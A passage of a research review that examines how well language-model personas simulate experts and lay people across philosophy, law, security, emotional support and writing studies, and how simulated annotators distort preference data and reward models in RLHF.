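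The sample also overrepresented North America, which accounted for 73.8% of the philosophers, compared with 50.4% in the full survey. This limits how far the results generalize, but it can't explain why the models differed from the people they were simulating. The figures for specialists among the 277 are less useful because each comes from fewer than five specialists. The full survey gives a better benchmark for ancient philosophy, and the models' average difference was more than two and a half times as large as the survey's. All seven models showed that effect.

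### Physicists and philosophers of science

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements about scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is. Ratings ran from 0 ("completely wrong") to 100 ("exactly right"). The statements included "Electrons exist" and the claim that general relativity is a tool for making predictions and does not reveal an underlying order of nature. They then had GPT-3.5-turbo, a now-obsolete OpenAI model, rate the statements in the role of each participant.

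The average simulated ratings were fairly close to the real ones, with a mean difference across statements of 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano did about as well on the physicists, at 8.6 and 8.5 points. Errors on individual statements ranged from 0.3 points on whether electrons exist to 24.6 on general relativity as a tool.

The model's error is about three and a half times the difference expected between two random halves of the physicist sample, which is about 2.4 points on an average statement. This estimate assumes that the physicists' ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, about what evenly spread ratings would have.

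The prompts for simulated philosophers contained much of the answer, because they stated each person's own position in the debate, such as structural realism, which holds that science reveals the world's structure but not what it is made of. The prompts for simulated physicists gave only each person's field, years of experience, and whether their work was theoretical or experimental and basic or applied. The physicists are therefore the stronger test, and the model's averages were about as accurate for them as for the philosophers.

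The difference between the professions is a harder test of a simulation than either profession's average. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera computed a realism score from 0 to 100 and a coherence score from 0 to 50. The coherence score measures how well a person's ratings fit a single position.

| Difference between the professions | Real | Simulated | Gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, physicists minus philosophers | 4.3 | 2.3 | 0.53 |
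| Coherence, philosophers minus physicists | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

The model got the direction of both differences right, but the first was half its real size and the second a quarter. The simulated physicists were 7.7 points less realist than the real ones, and the simulated philosophers 5.6 points less. As a result, the simulated physicists' average realism score was closer to the real philosophers' (3.4 points away) than to the real physicists'. The prompts included philosophers' opinions but not physicists', so the study cannot show how much of the shrinkage comes from the professions and how much from the prompts.

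The simulated experts were also more coherent than the real ones, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.0 for philosophers. The coherence score measures how little a person's ratings vary when disagreement with realism's rival is counted as agreement with realism. Someone who rated every statement 50 would therefore get the highest possible score without holding any position. The model's ratings clustered around a central value, while the humans' were often spread evenly or concentrated at one end of the scale. The researchers suggest, provocatively, that greater coherence might make machines the better philosophers, but some of it may come from cautious ratings.

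The two philosophy studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also found too little disagreement among simulated experts, whose ratings of each statement had a standard deviation 12 to 15 points smaller, on average, than the real experts' ratings. But they mainly judged the simulation by its averages, where it did well.

### Security analysts

Experts' answers can also depend on where they work. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed six professionals from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini Flash, answered the same questions about using AI in these centres. Each model simulated each person ten times, using details such as their role, industry and experience.

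The simulated answers matched those of the individual experts poorly. The experts' answers sometimes conflicted, while the simulated answers varied less, tended towards moderate options and often repeated generic best practice. Answers from different models also seldom agreed.

The study had only six experts, too few to show how well models simulate the profession. Many questions also asked for facts about a particular workplace, such as how far it had adopted AI, which no model could work out from a job title and an industry. The poor match is therefore only weak evidence that models misunderstand security, though it gives good reason to think that a persona prompt can't replace asking the analysts.

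In two further tests, Giarimpampa and colleagues asked models for the answers of whole groups. The first compared the models' answers with those of 20 practitioners in an earlier study. The two distributions looked close by Jensen–Shannon divergence but much less so by a chi-square measure, which heavily penalizes errors on rare answers, because the models too often chose options that practitioners seldom chose. The second test used industry surveys from 2017 to 2025. Real practices changed over this period, but the simulated answers barely reflected those changes. The match was no better for surveys published before the models' training data ended, so missing information about recent years can't fully explain the mismatch.

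### Changing the expert or changing the model

If a persona captured an expert's judgment, two models simulating the same expert should give similar answers, and one model simulating two experts should show where they differ. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 825 utterances by tutors. Two experts, A and B, had labelled each utterance with categories such as giving a hint or praising a result, and had then agreed on a final label. The researchers wrote each expert's persona from that expert's doctoral thesis. Four models labelled the same utterances with A's persona, with B's persona and with no persona.

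Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When one model changed persona, the kappa between its earlier and later answers was about 0.68 to 0.90. When two models used the same persona, the kappa between their answers was only about 0.48 to 0.64. The choice of model therefore affected the labels more than the choice of expert persona did.

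The personas also disagreed with each other less often than the experts did. The two real experts initially disagreed on 336 of the 825 utterances (41%), while GPT-4o's two simulated experts disagreed on 110 (13%). He and colleagues call the study preliminary, and a thesis may contain little about how its author would label a tutor's remark. With only two experts, the study also can't show whether other people would be easier to simulate.

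Simulated discussion did not make up for this. For the 336 disputed utterances, the researchers gave each of two GPT-4o agents one expert's original label and let them debate for up to ten rounds. The debates reached the experts' final decision 47.6% of the time with personas and 52.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance. About a tenth of the debates never reached a decision, and the researchers counted these as wrong. If the experts always settled on one of their two original labels, picking one of those labels at random would have done about as well.

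Simulated experts agreed too readily in an earlier experiment. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts in 48 teams play a wargame about a US-China crisis near Taiwan. Teams could choose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now obsolete, simulated teams of six, and a single model wrote each team's whole discussion.

Simulated teams using GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from human teams in how often they took 16 of the actions. That number fell to 10 with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-4o, so the newer models were less faithful by this measure. The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to discuss their options, and the researchers describe the players' conversations as having a "farcical harmony".

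Lamparth and colleagues tested extreme personas by describing every member of some simulated teams as a strict pacifist and every member of others as an aggressive sociopath. They found no significant difference between the actions the two kinds of team chose. Current models may follow such descriptions better, but developers should still test whether a persona changes a simulation's decisions, because a realistic description and fluent dialogue do not guarantee that it will.

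### What an expert persona changes

Many people start a prompt with "You are an expert in..." hoping for a better answer. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this changes a model's writing more reliably than its accuracy.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 personas on six models. On MMLU, the easier predecessor of the MMLU-Pro exam, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36, since only a pair of ones gives less than 3. With a mathematics expert persona, it counted nine such outcomes.

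The personas helped more with style and format. On a test in which another model scores written replies out of 10, science personas raised scores on science questions by 0.60 points, but coding personas lowered scores on programming questions by 0.65. The researchers attribute the science gain to more structured answers, which the scoring model rated higher, since the persona added no scientific facts. A "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that models refused from 53.2% to 70.9% on one benchmark. This shows that personas can change behaviour substantially when the model has already learned it in training.

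Hu, Rostami and Thomason suggest that a persona shifts a model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test it directly. By contrast, in two models trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning, nearly any persona raised scores in reasoning, coding and science, and a persona from the matching field helped no more than an unrelated one. These gains seem to have come more from the extra text than from the expertise it described.

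*Principled Personas* (2025), a larger comparison with somewhat more positive results, tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that expert personas usually improved performance or made no significant difference. More education or a closer specialism sometimes helped, but often had little or no effect. However, irrelevant details in the persona lowered performance by almost 30 percentage points in some cases. This matters for simulating experts because a realistic profile contains many details irrelevant to the question. Precautions against the problem worked only for the largest and most capable models.

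These results all measure answer quality, so they do not settle whether personas make simulations more faithful. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), which studies personas that real users attached to their requests, also argues that accuracy alone cannot capture what a persona does. A prompt that leaves accuracy unchanged might still make a model weigh risks as a physician would. But if a persona improves only format and tone, a simulated expert may sound more like a specialist while its judgments are no closer to a specialist's.

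### Missing knowledge and missing mistakes

A persona prompt can only draw on what the model has already learned. A model that cannot recognise a rare tumour will not recognise it when told "You are a radiologist", although it may describe the scan in more professional language. The prompt also cannot supply knowledge that specialists gain at work and never publish.

Developers can add knowledge by giving the model documents or experts' actual judgments. In the tutoring project, the two experts labelled difficult examples and explained their choices, and a model used these explanations to rewrite the labelling instructions. Models that followed the new instructions matched the experts' final labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for instructions that the experts had revised over six months. A few hours of expert judgment on well-chosen cases thus gave the models knowledge that a description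 of the experts had not.

On tasks where current models outperform specialists, simulating an expert raises the same problem as simulating a novice. Suppose specialists answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a model answers 95% correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, the model gives the same answer as a specialist

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77%

of the time. Adding random errors until the model is also right 80% of the time would not help, just as it did not for simulated pupils, because agreement would fall to 0.80² + 0.20² = 68%. Real specialists agree with one another more often than that if the same difficult cases mislead most of them. A faithful simulation would have to be wrong on those cases, and in the same way.

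Lower accuracy under an expert persona is therefore not evidence that the simulation is realistic. The model that miscounted the dice outcomes became less accurate, but few mathematicians would make that mistake.

Specialists' judgments can also depend on irrelevant factors. Shi and Haupt cite a 2012 study in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' verdicts. A faithful simulation of philosophers would show the same effect, even though this would make its verdicts less consistent.

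## When experts and lay people judge differently, whose judgment does the model give?

When a model simulated physicists and philosophers of science, it reproduced between a quarter and a half of the real differences between the two groups. The same test for experts and lay people would have both groups judge the same items, and have one model judge them twice, as an expert and as a lay person. The studies below instead used only one kind of prompt and compared the model's answers with those of both human groups.

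Such a comparison can still show where the model stands between the groups. Call this its position:

L = (model mean − lay mean) / (expert mean − lay mean)

L is 0 if the model matches lay people, 1 if it matches experts, and outside that range if it goes beyond either group. With both personas, gap recovery is the difference between two positions:

G = L(expert persona) − L(lay persona)

G depends on the model's answers in both positions. If a model gives the same answers when prompted as a doctor and as a patient, G is 0, even if they match doctors' answers perfectly.

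### Hidden fees

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) compared eight models with lay people and legal professionals. The human answers come from a 2020 study by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Roseanna Sommers. In the study's scenario, a seller promises a consumer that there are no fees, but the fine print allows a charge of $2.99 for every payment. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far the consumer had consented to the fee, how fair it was, and how likely a court was to enforce it. Lay people rated both consent and the likelihood of enforcement higher than the professionals did.

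The models answered once without a persona and once as members of the public, with details such as age, income, religion and politics. They never answered as lawyers. Arbel averaged each model's ratings and measured their distance from each human group:

d = √[(c − c′)² + (f − f′)² + (e − e′)²]

Here c, f and e are the model's average ratings for consent, fairness and enforceability, and c′, f′ and e′ are the group's.

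With lay personas, five models (GPT-5 Chat, DeepSeek R1, Grok-4-Fast, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Max) were closer to the lay people, and three (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium) were closer to the professionals. If each model were equally likely to be closer to either group, at least five of the eight would be closer to the lay people 36% of the time, so this is very weak evidence that models in general judge like lay people.

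Which group the models resembled also depended on the question. Their average was close to the lay average on enforceability and about midway between the two groups on consent. On fairness it was significantly below the lay average, but the two human groups did not differ significantly on that question. All eight models rated enforceability highest and fairness lowest. The professionals' ratings followed the same order, so the ranking cannot show which group a model resembles, although Arbel counts it as a sign of lay reasoning.

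Arbel calls the general method a *silicon randomised controlled trial*. The researcher randomly assigns each simulated participant to one of two versions of a story, and each participant answers in a new session with no memory of the others. Because no session contains both versions, the model cannot easily infer what the researcher is varying or adjust one answer to fit the other. The researcher then compares the average answers to the two versions, so a model that rates everything a point too high can still give the right difference.

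In one of these trials, the models judged a person who had failed to take a precaution 9.71 points more harshly on a 21-point scale when 90% of people took the precaution than when 10% did. Among lay people, the difference was 4.98 points. Both the models and lay people gave less weight to cost, although textbooks on negligence emphasise it. The models thus ranked the two factors as lay people did but overstated the effect of how common the precaution was. No lawyers answered these questions, so the trial compares the models with legal textbooks rather than legal experts.

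The contract study has less protection than this because it compares the ratings themselves rather than the difference between two versions of a story. More sessions would not help much either, because they would make each model's average more precise but the comparison would still include only eight models.

Lay personas moved six of the eight models closer to the lay people, and the average reduction in distance was only just significant (p = 0.049). The distance to the professionals did not change significantly. If the personas had only moved the answers from the professionals' view towards the lay people's, that distance should have grown. Part of the improvement may therefore come from correcting errors that had separated the models from both groups.

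### Federal judges and law students

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an expert role and repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges and 91 law students had decided the same appeal, based on a real war crimes case. The defendant was a military commander who had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether a conviction required proof that the support was specifically directed at the crimes. Half the participants received a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and half received one that favoured overturning it. The defendant was remorseful in some versions of the case and contemptuous of the court in others, which should have made no legal difference.

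GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times under a prompt that began "You are an appeals judge". The table shows the researchers' regression estimates of how the rate of upholding the conviction changed, in percentage points.

| Change in the case | Judges | Students | GPT-4o as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent favours overturning the conviction | +15 | −32 | −22 |
| Defendant is unsympathetic | +35 | +1 | −6 |

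Like the students, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy. If the students stand in for the lay group, GPT-4o's position is 0.21 on precedent and −0.21 on sympathy. Gap recovery would have the same values if GPT-4o could simulate the students perfectly, but Posner and Saran did not test whether it could.

The estimates are rough because there were so few judges. The interval around their response to precedent runs from −11 to +42 points, so they may have ignored precedent. GPT-4o worked from summaries of the longest documents because the full texts did not fit in its input, but other models gave largely similar results. A bigger limitation is that law students already have some legal training, so the experiment compares experienced experts with beginners rather than with the public.

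The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. When they asked it how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it predicted 17 or 18 (68% or 72%) in all four versions. In the two versions where precedent favoured upholding it, 40% of the actual judges upheld the conviction of the sympathetic defendant and 100% upheld that of the unsympathetic one.

Even after GPT-4o was told that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, sympathy had no significant effect on its decisions. The average difference from the judges' rates fell from 21 points to 18, but only because the model no longer responded to precedent.

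The judges never mentioned sympathy in their explanations, which suggests why this behaviour is hard to simulate. A model trained on written judgments would learn the legal reasons but little about the influence of sympathy. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges and 63% for the students. However, it did not reason like the students in every respect. The students discussed the effects of a ruling on future behaviour in 63% of their explanations, and GPT-4o never did.

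A second experiment has no lay group but distinguishes the written law from what judges do. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a task that 61 federal judges had already done, deciding which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the outcome that the experiment's designers considered legally correct every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Some of the judges may have been using discretion that the law allows, so their departures were not necessarily mistakes.

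### Judging emotional support

Models resemble experts much more when they rate texts against a written list of criteria. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to people describing their troubles on Reddit. It measured three behaviours: comforting the person (*Soothe*), offering another way to see the situation (*Reframe*), and agreeing with the person's account of who or what is to blame (*Endorse*). For example, if someone complains that a friend cancelled dinner because she doesn't care, "that must have hurt" soothes, while "you're right, she doesn't care" endorses.

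Two clinically trained raters scored 60 replies. Another 94 US adults scored those and 30 more, with about three people rating each reply. Two LLM judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies using the same framework as the clinically trained raters, while the lay raters used a version adapted for them. Only the model that wrote the replies was given the friend and therapist personas, so the study does not test whether a persona makes a judge rate more like an expert or a lay person.

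The researchers checked the lay raters' majority verdicts against cases on which both clinically trained raters agreed. *Sensitivity* is the share of present behaviours that the lay majority noticed, and *specificity* is the share of absent behaviours that it marked as absent. The last three columns give agreement as weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement.

| Behaviour | Lay sensitivity | Lay specificity | Lay and expert | Qwen, Claude and expert | Qwen, Claude and lay |
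|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 59% | 0.53 | 0.67, 0.72 | 0.40, 0.42 |
| Reframe | 67% | 80% | 0.51 | 0.71, 0.65 | 0.39, 0.30 |
| Endorse | 60% | 86% | 0.41 | 0.63, 0.65 | 0.40, 0.34 |

Lay raters missed 12 of the 30 clear cases of endorsement. They also rated the replies written as a friend about as helpful as those written as a therapist, although the friend's replies endorsed more and reframed less.

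Both LLM judges agreed more with the experts than with the lay raters on all three behaviours. But the lay ratings were very noisy, which lowers their agreement with any other ratings. A rough correction divides each kappa by the square root of the reliability of the averaged human ratings. For k raters whose individual agreement is r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives this reliability as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

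For Soothe, the corrected agreement is 0.71 and 0.76 with the experts and 0.55 and 0.58 with the lay raters. For Reframe, it is 0.79 and 0.72 with the experts and 0.54 and 0.42 with the lay raters. Endorse shows no clear difference, at 0.83 and 0.86 with the experts and 0.88 and 0.75 with the lay raters. The correction is least certain for Endorse, because agreement was only 0.08 among the lay raters and 0.40 even among the experts. The models therefore seem closer to the experts on Soothe and Reframe, but the human ratings for Endorse are too noisy to tell.

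An earlier study, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern with more conversations and older models. Three experts, crowdworkers and three models rated 200 supportive conversations on 21 questions. The models received the questions with a few example ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, about the same as the experts' agreement with one another (0.58). Its median agreement with the crowdworkers was 0.30, and it agreed more with the experts than with the crowdworkers on 20 of the 21 questions. The crowdworkers' median agreement with the experts was 0.33 according to the results for individual questions, but the paper's discussion gives 0.20.

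Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 questions, but they may still have been right about how the replies felt. One of the four datasets included ratings by the people who had asked for support, and on six of its nine questions those ratings were closer to the crowdworkers' than to the experts'. Kumar and colleagues caution that crowdworkers and support seekers may both have been generous. But if their ratings reflect how people felt, a judge that resembles experts would be a poor substitute for the person receiving the support.

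The pattern also appears in ratings of written summaries. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 agreed more with experts than with crowdworkers on coherence, consistency and relevance. On consistency, Gemma 3's agreement with the experts was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance, while the crowd's agreement with the experts was −0.35. The exception was fluency, on which the two models and the crowd all agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. In the study of supportive conversations, fluency was also the only question on which Gemini was closer to the crowd than to the experts, and the difference was slight.

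### Trained writers and general readers

Experts and lay people can disagree even more about creative writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate writing programmes, and three models to imitate well-known authors. The writers and 131 lay readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

When the models worked from prompts, the writers preferred the human passages in 82.7% of comparisons, while the lay readers preferred the AI passages. After the models were fine-tuned on each author's complete works, the writers preferred the AI passages 62% of the time, and the lay readers still preferred them. The size of an expert–lay gap therefore depends on the texts as well as on the people judging them, and how well a model reproduces the gap on one set of texts may not hold for another.

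The groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional effect, while the writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and the use of imagery and syntax. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) similarly found that a cluster of mostly lay readers gave more weight to readability and varied vocabulary, while another of mostly experts gave more weight to expressive style and the development of themes.

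In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, models wrote passages but did not judge them, so the results show how expert and lay judgments differ but not whether models can reproduce that difference. Researchers could easily test this by asking a model to judge the same pairs as a trained writer and as a general reader. Lay readers liked the passages that prompted models wrote and writers did not, but this is only indirect evidence of how those models would judge, since a model may recognise good writing that it cannot produce.

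### Lay taste, doctrine or written criteria?

The table lists the studies in which experts, less expert people and models all judged the same items.

| Study | Human groups | What the model received | Which group it was closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbel | Legal professionals, the public | Lay personas, or no persona | Lay people for 5 of 8 models |
| Posner and Saran | Federal judges, law students | The role of an appeals judge | Students |
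| Chi and colleagues | Clinically trained raters, US adults | A rubric | Experts on two behaviours, unclear on the third |
| Kumar and colleagues | Communication experts, crowdworkers | Questions with example ratings | Experts on 20 of 21 questions |
| *LLM Judges Can Encode More* | Summary experts, crowdworkers | Criteria for summaries | Experts on 3 of 4 criteria |

One hypothesis is that models follow lay taste because ordinary people wrote much of their training text. The contract study supports this only weakly, and the ratings of emotional support and summaries are evidence against it. The students' decisions in the war crimes case are weak evidence either way, because an ordinary person might not have followed precedent as closely as the students did.

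The idea that models follow expert doctrine explains the results on legal decisions better. GPT-4o and GPT-5 applied the law more consistently than the judges did, so their answers matched how experts are supposed to decide rather than how the judges decided. But the idea does not explain the results on hidden fees. Legal professionals expected less enforcement than lay people did, and the models' answers were close to those of the lay people, even though their training data presumably included contract law textbooks.

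The third hypothesis, that the answer depends on whether the field's criteria are written down, fits the evidence best if "written down" means written in the prompt. The war crimes case came with a precedent, and the models rating emotional support and summaries had explicit criteria. The contract story came with no legal rule, and the models were divided. On this account, a model applies the standard in its prompt. This brings it closer to experts when they apply the same standard and further from them when, like the judges, they do not.

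Results for individual questions give the rule some support. In Kumar and colleagues' study, Gemini's agreement with the experts was 0.86 on whether a supporter had encouraged the other person to say more, which a reader can check by looking for questions. It was 0.17 on whether a reply dismissed someone's emotions. The experts also agreed less with one another on that question, but the drop was much smaller. An exception is that Gemini did fairly well on whether a reply showed understanding, even though the experts themselves found that question hard to agree on.

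Even a written rubric can leave out what experts know about applying it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges came closest to human raters when the rubric described something visible in the text. They did worse when a score depended on unwritten conventions, such as comparing an essay with other English learners' essays. The study could not separate the effect of these conventions from other possible causes, including a general tendency to avoid top marks.

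Five studies are too few to settle the matter, especially since their results partly shaped this version of the hypothesis. The studies also differ in subject, models and human samples, and none covers code or the diagnosis of physical illness. Rubrics can't be the whole explanation, because lay raters received them too and still judged differently from the experts. The lay raters may have had less training, read the instructions less carefully or cared about other things.

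A direct test would present the same items with and without the experts' criteria, and ask each model to judge them as an expert and as a lay person. If the criteria bring both personas' judgments close to the experts', they will make the simulated expert more faithful and the simulated lay person less so. A developer who gives a simulated patient a clinician's rubric could then lose the difference between patients' and clinicians' judgments that the simulation was supposed to measure.

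## What happens to preference data when the annotators are simulated?

A model that fails to simulate the differences between experts and lay people does the most damage when developers use its judgments to train another model, because the error then affects every answer the trained model gives.

### From a persona to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides training on human preferences into four steps: comparing replies, combining the judgments, training a reward model on the combined judgments, and adjusting the assistant to earn high scores from that model.

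In simulation, a model replaces the human annotators in the first step. A developer gives the model a persona, such as a pharmacist, and two replies to a question about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure medicine. One reply explains the risk to the kidneys at length, and the other is short and friendly but doesn't mention the risk. The model's choice between them becomes the label.

Differences between groups can vanish at every step. A simulated pharmacist and a simulated patient may pick the same reply. If they pick different ones, a majority vote keeps only the more common choice. The reward model then gives each reply a single score, which can't be high for pharmacists and low for patients unless the prompt says who is asking. Finally, post-training moves the assistant towards the higher-scoring reply and can sharpen a narrow preference into a near certainty.

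The last three losses also happen with human labels, but a developer who recorded who gave each label can separate the groups later. Separating them doesn't help if simulated pharmacists and patients gave the same labels to begin with.

Combining labels can look like an improvement. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had a model score replies as 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and used these scores in place of human preferences. Their system explained 57.5% of the variance when each target score came from one randomly chosen persona, and 69.5% when it was the average of all 14. The average was easier to predict because averaging removed the personas' disagreements.

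Developers can also have language models label preference pairs without a persona, in which case the models apply written criteria rather than simulate anyone in particular. For the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models labelled pairs by following the human annotators' guidelines, with up to eight labelled pairs as examples.

### What the reward model learns

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe the widely used Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two replies' scores into the probability that someone prefers reply A to reply B:

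P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score from the reward model. If a share p of the labels favour A, the reward model does best when P = p, just as a base model does best when it reproduces the real split of opinions. Solving for the difference in scores, called the margin, gives

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

Suppose experts prefer an accurate answer to a more pleasing but inaccurate one 80% of the time, and lay people do so 35% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the pooled rate is 57.5%. A simulator that ignores the persona might give this rate for everyone, including its simulated experts.

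An assistant that starts out equally likely to give either answer ends up giving the accurate one with odds of exp(margin/β) to 1, where β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Source of the labels | Prefer the accurate answer | Margin | Assistant gives it, β = 1 | Assistant gives it, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real experts | 80% | +1.39 | 80% | Over 99.9% |
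| Real lay people | 35% | −0.62 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Simulated experts | 57.5% | +0.30 | 57.5% | 95% |

With the weaker penalty, the simulated experts' labels seem almost as good as the real ones, but they do harm when accuracy competes with something else. If a warm tone adds 0.5 to a reply's score, a blunt accurate reply still scores 0.89 higher than a warm inaccurate one with the real experts' labels. With the simulated experts' labels, the warm inaccurate reply scores 0.20 higher, and at β = 0.1 the assistant gives it 88% of the time.

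If the developer wanted to know what lay people like, the simulator's error would reverse the result. The simulated lay people would also choose the accurate answer 57.5% of the time, so the assistant would learn to give that answer, even though 65% of real lay people like it less. That might be good for their health, but it would not reflect their preferences.

Collecting more labels from the same simulator makes the estimated margin more precise but leaves it 1.08 below the real experts' margin. The standard error of the margin is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of labels. With 100 simulated labels, the 95% interval runs from −0.09 to +0.70, and with 10,000 it runs from +0.26 to +0.34. Even four real experts would give a slightly better estimate of the share of experts who prefer the accurate answer, with a typical error of 20 percentage points compared with the simulator's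 22.5.

A large simulated sample can also make a tiny effect look important. In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün created 5,000 synthetic villagers with demographic traits and personalities, collected 50,000 preference pairs from them, and used the pairs to train a Llama 3 model. They report that more educated villagers benefited more from the training. The estimated coefficient for education was 0.0008 on scores from 0 to 1, but it was highly statistically significant because there were so many simulated judgments. They also found no significant differences by age or income and call this encouraging, but villagers who were too alike would produce the same result. Llama 3 both generated the data and judged the outcome, and there were no human answers to check either against.

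### Early tests

Some early results with simulated annotators were good. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system for testing training methods cheaply with simulated labels. Its simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. Rankings of 11 models based on simulated labels and on human labels correlated at 0.98.

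Labels from a single GPT-4 annotator varied less than crowdworkers' labels, which agreement with the majority didn't show. On a measure of how often single labels depart from the majority, crowdworkers scored 0.35 and the GPT-4 annotator 0.1. This difference affected the conclusions researchers would have drawn about training. With human labels, training the assistant to earn ever higher rewards eventually made people like its replies less. With the GPT-4 annotator's labels, this decline didn't appear, so a developer relying on them would have trained for too long.

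Dubois and colleagues restored the decline by using 13 combinations of model and prompt and flipping a random 25% of the labels. But random flips do not bring back differences between groups, and they halve any that remain, because a preference rate of p becomes 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), or 0.25 + 0.5p. For example, experts at 80% and lay people at 35% move to 65% and 42.5%.

Training on the more realistic labels also produced a worse assistant. People preferred the assistant trained on human labels to a fixed OpenAI model in 55% of comparisons, the one trained on GPT-4's consistent labels in 50%, the one trained on the varied and noisy labels in 43%, and the starting model in 44%. A simulator useful for predicting how a training method will behave with human labels may therefore be a poor source of labels for a finished product.

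*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested synthetic labels by training a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. The synthetic labels came from a hand-written scoring rule rather than a language model. Each human label was the majority vote of 50 people on a pair of movements.

Synthetic and human labels worked about equally well until the last round of feedback. After that round, figures trained on synthetic labels reached 96% of the best achievable score for standing, compared with 61% for those trained on human labels. For walking, the scores were 91% and 80%. People found it harder to tell good movements apart as the figure improved. The comparison favours the synthetic labels, though, because the rule that produced them also scored the results.

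### Where experts and ordinary annotators differ

Testing whether a simulation preserves the gap between expert and lay preferences requires knowing how large the real gap is. Few datasets can be used to measure it, because most don't have both groups judge the same replies. MultiPref is an exception. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it as 10,461 pairs of replies, each judged by two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers.

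*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares expert and crowdworker labels on the 2,885 pairs where both experts agreed with each other and both crowdworkers did too. The two groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and the other differences involved ties. Across the full dataset, however, the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs.

Much of the difference between the groups could therefore come from individual taste. Suppose experts and crowdworkers were one population, and on every pair of replies 65% of people preferred one, 17% preferred the other and 18% called it a tie. Two people would disagree 52% of the time. If two pairs of people each agreed on a label, the two labels would still differ 23% of the time and name opposite winners 10% of the time, close to what Jha found. Real pairs of replies vary in how much they divide people,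 which should lower the expected differences, so the groups may still genuinely differ, but the comparison doesn't show by how much.

Averages hide these disagreements. The ranking of the six models in MultiPref was the same with expert and crowd labels, and each model's win rate moved by less than three percentage points. Jha estimates that with ten models, at least two would probably swap places. But a reward model learns from individual pairs, where the choice of annotators matters much more than in a ranking.

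Three LLM judges without personas agreed slightly more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. In the ratings of emotional support, by contrast, judges with written criteria were closer to experts. The three judges were also unreliable, reversing 24% to 45% of their choices when the two replies swapped places. Jha withdrew an initial explanation of why the judges favored the crowd's choices after the most consistent judges showed the smallest effect, and the cause remains unknown.

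Zhang and colleagues studied why MultiPref's annotators disagree. In about 39% of pairs, annotators preferred different replies and at least one felt strongly. Most of these disagreements came from differences in taste or from unclear requests. Length contributed to 38% of the disputed pairs they examined, and errors in a reply contributed to only 14%. Another 10% involved how technical a reply should be, where one would most expect experts and beginners to differ.

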